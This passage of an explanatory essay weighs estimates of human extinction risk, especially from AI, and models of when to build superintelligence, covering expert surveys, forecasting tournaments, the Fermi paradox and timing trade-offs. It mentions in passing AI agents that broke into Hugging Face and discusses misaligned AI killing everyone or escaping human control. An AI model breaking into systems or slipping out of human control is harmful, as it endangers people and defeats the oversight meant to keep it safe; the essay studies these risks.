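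The bias is much smaller if science can sometimes arise early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. The few species that reached science would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average, so they would have a short record of survival. Our record is long, which suggests that our extinction risk is not that high. In a model of this kind, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the bias raises the 1 in 14,000 ceiling by a factor of only about 1.2. They doubt that early science was practically impossible, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. That is a reasonable reply, though making art requires much less knowledge than dating fossils.

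Selection effects matter less for disasters that leave survivors. Most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence about how often such wars start. It is much weaker evidence about what fraction of them would kill everyone.

### What do people estimate?

The oldest poll still in wide use is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, which collected participants' best guesses at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped calculate the upper limit on extinction risk from natural causes, published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts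 over periods of up to about two years.

Other surveys cover only AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers given in May and June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts.

Two people gave the figures that caused the most alarm in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's. When a BBC interviewer put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, Hinton answered that "nobody knows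 how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

| Date | Question | Time span | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (historical) | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Conference participants | Median 19% |
| 2020 (historical) | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years | Toby Ord | 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI |
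| 2022 (historical) | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Experts and superforecasters, 169 in all | Medians of 6% (experts) and 1% (superforecasters) |
| 2023 (historical) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Panel of AI experts | Medians of 2% (slow AI progress) and 10% (rapid) |
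| September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Evan Hubinger | More than 10% |
| September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |

The older estimates were all made before the agents and self-improvement results of 2026, and the 2022 tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A newer survey, described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. But people with very different estimates of the risk can share that policy preference.

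We can compare estimates over different time spans by using the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet. If the risk is spread evenly, the tournament experts' 6% works out at about 1 in 1,300 a year, and the superforecasters' 1% at about 1 in 7,800. Even the superforecasters' rate is above the natural ceiling. Hubinger's 10% works out at about 1 in 95 a year, but he does not think the risk is spread evenly. He considers today's models a low risk and worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

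Converting the estimates can't remove the differences between the questions they answer. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives Hinton's 10% near another 10%, from more than 270 experts whom the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted. Their figure is the chance that AI causes over a million deaths (about 1 in 8,000 people worldwide) or over $100 billion in losses within five years, unless people introduce more safeguards. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, MIT AI researcher Max Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI in the next few decades at "way above 50%" if the race to build it goes completely unchecked.

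Estimates also change as people repeat them. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the time frame of Hubinger's estimate from "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four.

Estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from the 2023 survey with a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event about the danger. Their mean estimate before the event began was 50.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals, from under 0.01% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

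The 2023 survey has one advantage over all of these because AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the question. The median was 5% or 10% in every version, as its *FAQ* explains, so the result does not depend on a particular wording. But a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%, more than three times the median, so the same researchers can seem calm or frightened depending on which figure a headline uses.

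### How much of the risk is nuclear?

Nuclear war is the man-made danger with the longest history, but it makes up a small part of most estimates. It accounted for 1 percentage point of the 19% in the 2008 poll. Ord put it at 1 in 1,000 over the next century, less than a hundredth of his total. In the tournament, experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.074%, according to figures in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. These are only very roughly 9% and 7% of each group's total, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all of them.

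The 2008 answers may explain why the share is small. Respondents gave a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people by 2100, but only a 1% chance that they would kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the figures were 5% and 0.05%. For superintelligent AI, both were 5%. The typical respondent apparently thought that most disasters would leave survivors, but that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

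Forecasters disagree even about which dangers are more likely. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Some of this gap arises because an existential catastrophe can be a permanent loss of humanity's potential without extinction, but hardly all of it. The 2008 respondents put the risk from nanotechnology weapons at 5%, the same as AI. Almost two decades later, nobody has built a molecular assembler, which suggests that these rankings depend heavily on what seems imminent at the time.

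### Did the tournament bring people closer together?

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for good forecasts. Few people changed their minds. Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. They were closest on nuclear war, although even there the experts' estimate of extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters'.

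Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found the stalemate hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence. It makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, especially about events too distant for them ever to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

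Some participants blamed the format, which had them write to each other in comment threads. One remembered waiting over a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample, because 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

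A smaller follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions, resolvable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. This is more promising than another round of debate, because events can eventually settle the questions.

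Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions, 38 of the 172, have already been resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

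This does not show that the experts were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than if they had assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with how much risk a person saw by 2100.

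The errors about AI still matter because the speed of progress affects the risk. The 2026 panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and considers only those two cases would raise their overall estimate from 2.8% to 6% if they raised the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50%. A sceptic whose low estimate rested on slow progress therefore has good reason to raise it. The reason is much weaker for a sceptic who expects people to keep control of even very capable AI.

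### Is the silent sky a warning?

Another attempt to estimate the danger uses astronomy. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the 1990s that if civilisations often arose and spread between the stars, we should see signs of them. We see none, so at least one step between lifeless matter and a spreading civilisation must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity is already past it if it was the origin of life, but our prospects are poor if civilisations usually destroy themselves at about our stage.

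Anders Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reply in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence can be explained without self-destruction. For self-destruction to explain it, nearly every civilisation would have to destroy itself, because if even 1% of a large number survived, they would fill the sky with signs. More importantly, scientists are so uncertain about how easily life begins that an empty galaxy should not surprise them.

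As a simplified example, suppose that the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that civilisations arise on one planet in 10 million, which would give 1,000 of them, and a 50% chance that they arise on one in 10²⁰, which would give practically none. The average is 500 civilisations, which makes silence look very surprising, even though there is a 50% chance that we are alone.

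We can add a 1% chance that every civilisation destroys itself, and assume that otherwise some would survive and be visible. Silence then raises the chance of universal self-destruction from 1% to only 2%, and the chance that civilisations are rare from 50% to 99%. For someone who started out 99% sure that civilisations were common, the same silence would raise the chance of universal self-destruction from 1% to about 50%.

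The strength of Hanson's warning therefore depends on how confident we are that life starts easily. Our own existence is little evidence of that, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where life had begun. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord call pessimism based on the silence "unfounded", which is nearly right given what we know now. Finding life that began independently on Mars would make the warning much more serious. Even then, the warning would be a poor guide to the risk from AI, because a machine that had killed its makers might itself spread through the galaxy, and we see no sign of such machines either.

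### What can anyone do with these numbers?

Hinton himself has said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Estimates of extinction risk are hard to disprove because nobody could check them after an extinction, and survival barely counts against them. Someone who considered estimates of 10% and 0.1% for the next decade equally likely to be right would, after ten safe years, still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of being right.

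Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback is slow and nobody knows which early events are good guides to the distant outcome. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, though the examples of rare events shown with the odds may explain some of the difference. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed, but even a thousandth of that effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

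If the 2026 panel tends to exaggerate, it probably does so for both slow and rapid progress, so the fivefold ratio between its two estimates is better evidence than either percentage. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that one reason for the difference is that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a very large one. Evidence on this may come within a few years. The panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

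How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A government that would act on a 1% risk of extinction this century does not need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but for one that would act only above 5%, these surveys cannot show whether the risk is high enough.

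## Is it safer to reach superintelligence sooner or later?

The best time to build superintelligence depends on these estimates. If it would protect people from engineered viruses and runaway replicators, delaying it leaves them exposed to those dangers for longer. But if superintelligence is itself the greatest danger, an extra year of preparation may improve humanity's chance of survival more than an extra year of that protection would. Delay would also postpone the other benefits, but this section considers only survival.

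### Why might superintelligence need to come first?

The case for hurrying is mainly about the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom argued in 2002 that an early superintelligence would reduce other dangers. It could advise governments and speed up work on defences against self-replicating nanomachines, which would shorten the time people are vulnerable to them. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, and that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever they did.

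Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces it without superintelligence's help and has a 72% chance of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 1%, that chance rises to 79%. So it can make sense to develop the more dangerous technology first.

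The advantage disappears if building superintelligence early raises its own risk from 20% to a little over 27%. The argument also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence eventually. If nobody ever built it, people would face only the 10% risk from nanotechnology, although Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as a catastrophe too.

Bostrom allowed one possible exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, a process called uploading. Someone who thinks uploaded people would make safer superintelligences than AI systems might therefore want nanotechnology first.

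### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but he once argued for reaching it as fast as possible. A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes a 1999 message in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He thought the most realistic dates were 2020 for a self-improving AI that surpassed humans and before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology.

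Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, explained how AI might arrive before nanotechnology. By then he thought that, at the current rate of progress, there was an even chance of nanotechnology by 2010. He expected AI around 2020 and uploading around 2040. He thought uploading was too far off to arrive before nanotechnology, but that AI would be relatively easy to accelerate, so he set a target of 2010 for AI and hoped for 2005. If nanotechnology came first anyway, he wanted some people to survive in space stations while others ran a self-improving AI on the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He did not think humanity could be "picky" about what kind of singularity it got.

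By June 2001, Yudkowsky had become more selective about the kind of AI he wanted. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to build Friendly AI, which would benefit people and continue to do so as it improved itself. He argued that making AI safe would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than making nanotechnology safe would reduce the risk from AI. Bostrom made the same argument about which technology should come first, and it does not depend on which one is more dangerous.

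Yudkowsky also thought that waiting would make AI itself more dangerous. As computers became more powerful, building an AI would take less skill, until a good hacker could do it and someone might even do it by accident. Making the AI friendly would take as much understanding as before. Delay would therefore allow more developers, including less capable ones, to build AI. He thought that with extremely powerful computers, humanity might survive ten leading AI projects but not a hundred.

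He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would need less than a tenth as much programming time for the safety work as for the rest of the AI. If that were true, a careful developer would be only slightly slower than a careless one, and developers could hurry without skipping the safety work.

So in 2001 he wanted people to build a Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough to run one, not just any AI as fast as possible. The deadline was wrong, since 2015 passed without a war fought with nanotechnology.

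### Why did he change his mind?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the change to late 2002. He concluded then that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have ended in disaster, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He had accepted for years that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but had assumed that the singularity would go well if humanity survived to reach it. Even after he began working on Friendly AI, he had not really believed he could fail.

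He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed without complete knowledge. He now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk. His new rule was not to proceed until he was certain it was safe.

In the comments below the essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that this was a risky strategy. He argued that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing the safety work first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky answered that researchers could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time pressure. Legg's objection is a good reason to doubt that one careful group could protect everyone, but it is not a reason for that group to hurry, because an unsafe AI would be just as dangerous if the careful group built it.

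In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky does not withdraw the argument about order. If developers knew how to make a superintelligence safe, it would still be better to have one before nanotechnology than after. But he was no longer confident that they would know how in time.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues still hoped that a Friendly AI would help avert nuclear war. But they warned that an AI with human-level research ability might become superintelligent before researchers and governments could develop adequate safety measures. Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had been ready to risk a dangerous AI to escape a war, had reversed his priorities by 2023. He wrote in an essay for *Time* that governments should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs.

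### What would people do with more time?

The case for waiting starts from estimates that AI is the largest single danger. Ord, for example, attributed to AI more than half of the total risk he estimated for the next century. If he is right, hurrying to escape the other dangers means facing the largest one earlier, with less preparation.

Preparation takes time partly because some steps have to happen in sequence. Researchers cannot test a method for reading an AI's goals until someone has invented it, and regulators cannot require it until tests show that it works. Hiring twice as many people would therefore not make the work go twice as fast.

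A year of delay might also be more useful at some times than at others. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected in 2010 that learning how to reduce the risks would get easier as advanced AI came closer. This seems right, since the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face gave investigators evidence about how AI systems behave together that nobody could have collected in 2001. A pause shortly before superintelligence would let researchers study systems that closely resembled the dangerous one. But companies and governments would have the strongest reasons to keep going at that point, so such a pause might be the hardest to enforce.

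Yudkowsky's 2001 point about computing power is still a serious objection to some kinds of delay. If developers stopped training advanced AI for ten years while chips kept improving, many more groups might be able to build a superintelligence after the pause than before it. The pause would make people safer only if it helped safety research more than it helped careless developers.

### State risks and step risks

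In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. For example, a civilisation that cannot deflect asteroids faces about twice as much risk of an impact in two centuries as in one. A step risk comes from a particular transition and ends once the transition is over. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

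The creation of superintelligence is mainly a step risk, while the dangers it might protect people from are mostly state risks. A simple model shows how to weigh one against the other. Let *h* be the yearly background risk from everything except superintelligence, and let *s*(*T*) be the risk of the transition after a delay of *T* years. The chance of surviving both the delay and the transition is

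e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *s*(*T*))

Suppose that the transition risk is

*s*(*T*) = 0.2e^(−*T*/10)

The risk from superintelligence would be 20% if it were built now, about 7% after ten years of preparation and about 3% after twenty. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either the risk or how fast preparation reduces it.

| Yearly background risk | Best delay | Survival with best delay | Survival with no delay | Survival with 50-year delay |
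|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 23 years | 94% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 14 years | 89% | 80% | 78% |
| 1% | 8 years | 84% | 80% | 61% |
| 2% | 2 years | 80.3% | 80% | 37% |
| 2.5% or more | None | 80% | 80% | 29% or less |

The 2.5% threshold comes from the first year of preparation, which raises the chance of surviving the transition from 80% to about 82%, a relative improvement of roughly 2.5%. Waiting that year is worthwhile only if the background risk during it is smaller. Later years bring smaller improvements, so even at a low background risk, it is eventually better to stop waiting.

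With no delay, the chance of survival is 80% whatever the background risk. Once the background risk reaches 2.5%, any waiting lowers that chance.

Published estimates put the background risk well below that threshold. The estimate from the 2022 tournament's experts comes to about 0.08% a year, even with AI included, and at that rate the best delay in the model is over 30 years. But Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of a 70% chance of extinction is much higher, at about 7% a year when spread evenly over the 16 years to 2015. At that rate, the best delay in the model is zero.

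His later views also fit the model. With a background risk of 2%, the best delay rises from 2 years to 17 if the transition risk starts at 90% instead of 20%. Someone who revised their estimates of both risks, as he seems to have done, would go from wanting to hurry to wanting to wait.

Whether rushing to build friendly AI is safer depends on whether it is more likely to save future lives or to cause extinction, not on how many lives are at stake. The satirical forum post multiplies 10⁵² possible future lives by a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that rushing would save them. That gives a trillion lives, which at $3,000 each would justify spending $3 quadrillion. But an equally small chance that rushing would cause extinction gives an equally large number of lives lost.

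### What if waiting does not make the transition safer?

If delay brings no progress on safety, *s* stays at 20%, and any delay lowers the chance of survival as long as the background risk is above zero. Waiting 23 years at a background risk of 0.2% a year would then lower the chance of survival from 80% to 76%, instead of raising it to 94%.

If preparation takes 50 years to make the progress it makes in ten in the original model, waiting is worthwhile only if the background risk is below 0.5% a year. But at 0.2%, the best delay rises from 23 years to 39, because the transition is still quite dangerous after 23 years. Even with the longer delay, the chance of survival is lower than in the original model, at 84%.

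The model also assumes that a successful transition ends the background risk completely. If superintelligence did nothing about viruses or nuclear weapons, people would face those dangers for just as long no matter when it arrived. Hurrying would then make no one safer, and it would be better to keep preparing for as long as preparation helped.

The background risk is also unlikely to stay constant. AI systems well short of superintelligence could raise it by helping people design viruses, or lower it by helping them develop vaccines and find flaws in software. A pause that covered only the most capable systems would leave both effects in place.

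### Could faster growth lower the total risk?

In "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell consider technological progress in general, not only AI. They argue that speeding it up can lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk per year for a while.

Faster progress could be safer partly because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Growth also makes people richer. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and a richer future is more worth protecting, so a wealthier society should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may then rise at first and fall later. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution, which often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once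 people can afford to clean it up.

The result holds only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough. If it stayed above some fixed level above zero forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain, and faster growth could not prevent it. The argument about wealth also assumes that governments will turn people's willingness to pay into actual protection. They may not, because a country that gives up growth for safety bears the whole loss, while people everywhere, including those not yet born, share the benefit.

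The most important assumption for superintelligence is that the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is, and not on how fast it changes. Suppose that humanity needs 100 years to cross a dangerous stretch of technology at the normal pace, with a risk of 0.5% a year. Its chance of getting across is 61%. If progress goes twice as fast, the crossing takes 50 years, and the result depends on what happens to the yearly risk:

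| Yearly risk at double speed | Chance of getting across |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 78% |
| Doubles to 1% | 61% |
| Quadruples to 2% | 37% |

The top row is a pure state risk, which moving faster reduces. In the middle row, each new invention carries its own risk, so moving twice as fast means people take the same risks in half the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that the bottom row would apply if a century of progress happened in a decade, because governments would have less time to respond to each invention.

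Aschenbrenner and Trammell therefore give a good reason not to stay long at a dangerous level of technology, such as one where viruses are easy to make and there is no defence against them. Their argument is a much weaker reason to hurry towards superintelligence, because the danger there comes largely from the transition, and developers may need the extra years to learn how to make the first system safe.

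## How much benefit is it worth giving up to lower the risk?

The delay that gives humanity the best chance of survival may not be the best delay overall, because people go without the cures and wealth that superintelligence might bring while they wait. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that the loss from delay is enormous, but that reducing the risk matters far more.

Very advanced technology could support a huge number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Each year of delay loses some of those lives, but a catastrophe that destroyed humanity would lose all of them. Bostrom therefore concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should try to make technological development safe rather than fast.

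Suppose that civilisation could last a billion years and that every year would be about equally good. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would add 10 million years to its expected length, and so would be worth a delay of at least 10 million years. (Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of extinction and not the cost of delay, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* points out.)

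Bostrom had already proposed a rule based on similar reasoning in his 2002 paper on existential risks. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It is only a rule of thumb, because other things matter too.

The 10-million-year figure depends on counting people who do not yet exist. A long delay looks much worse to someone who will die before it ends.

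### What do people alive today stand to lose?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

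In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone. The launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. This startling figure depends on the extra centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If it added all the centuries but people valued each year of life 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's method would give a limit of 44%.

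His next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The expected years of life per person, if the launch comes after *t* years, are

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and *r* is how fast research reduces that chance. The first term counts the years people live while they wait, and the second counts the years they can expect afterwards. These are some of the delays that maximise the total:

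| Yearly reduction in AI risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense in this model only if the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research is fast, a short delay provides most of the benefit of waiting, and if it is very slow, too many people die before it helps.

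Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, depending on safety tests. Effective anti-ageing treatments that arrived without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait.

The delays in the table are probably too short, even if only existing people count. The table uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years but means that 22% of them die in the first ten. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, though it will rise among people alive today as they age. With a death rate of 0.8% a year, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight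 months.

If superintelligence could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million deaths, while extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

That figure is an average across people whose interests differ. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom adds that poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would favour shorter delays.

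In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does not claim to have found the best date, and he says in a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would also affect the choice. In the forum discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. His model is most useful for measuring what existing people would lose by waiting. It gives no weight to human extinction beyond the deaths of people alive today.

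### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. In a model that Charles Jones of Stanford University presented in a 2023 talk, a planner chooses how many years to use a dangerous AI that makes people richer. According to notes from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), the planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being people get from what they consume. Jones published the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

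In one example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. People might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for incomes 50 times higher after 40 years, according to The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short summary of the results.

We can reproduce these figures by assuming that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year, and that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then chooses the number of years *T* that maximises

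e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*)

The answer is 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have had a 33% chance of extinction.

The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, as in this example, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If it is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and well-being starts at 6 on the same scale and can never rise above 7, however rich people become. The planner would then stop using AI after four and a half years, when people were 57% richer and had faced a 4% risk. Even immediate, unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 14%.

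Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI reduced death rates as well as raising incomes. This makes sense because someone who already has plenty of possessions may still want another healthy decade.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They compare an economy that grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with one that grows by 30% a year with a benevolent AI in charge. The second option carries some risk that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. They discount future benefits by 3% a year. The middle column below shows the highest risk they find acceptable, and the last column shows the highest acceptable risk in their model if we value a year of life as we did for Jones's example.

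| Relative risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner | If a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic and conclude that people should not build such an AI unless it is almost completely safe. But the 0.28% figure depends on an implausible assumption about how good life already is. Their model gives life a value of zero when people consume only the minimum they need to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times this minimum, as if people could survive on a dollar a year and now consumed $47,000. At a risk aversion of 1.5, life today would already be 99.5% as good as it could ever be, so extra wealth could hardly improve it.

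With the more modest value in the last column, the acceptable risk still falls sharply as risk aversion rises, but it does not get close to zero. A limit of 8% or 16% is close to some experts' estimates of the risk from AI, so it is unclear from the model whether to go ahead.

Growiec and Prettner's case for spending more on safety holds up better. With a risk aversion of 1, they find it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With the more modest value of life, the figure is still 80%. This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30% a year, people who gave up 87.5% would be only about seven years behind. The result suggests that present spending on safety, which Growiec and Prettner put at close to zero as a share of the world economy, is far too low, though it does not show that any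 amount of money could remove the risk.

All these calculations concern what would be best for people in general. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore persuade a selfish developer to launch sooner, which could cancel out some of their benefit. Growiec and Prettner also worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

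### How much future is there to save?

Discounting benefits at 3% a year makes people a century from now count only about 5% as much as people today. Bostrom's argument for accepting very long delays counts them equally, but the philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out a different weakness in it.

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be far worse because no one would survive to rebuild, so humanity's whole future would be lost too. But the size of that loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

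Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only 4*v*. If people removed all of this century's risk, they would be certain of *v* from this century and then face the same 4*v* future, for a total of 5*v*. The gain is exactly *v*, whatever *r* is. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add a twentieth of *v*, which is worth about five years of delay, not 10 million.

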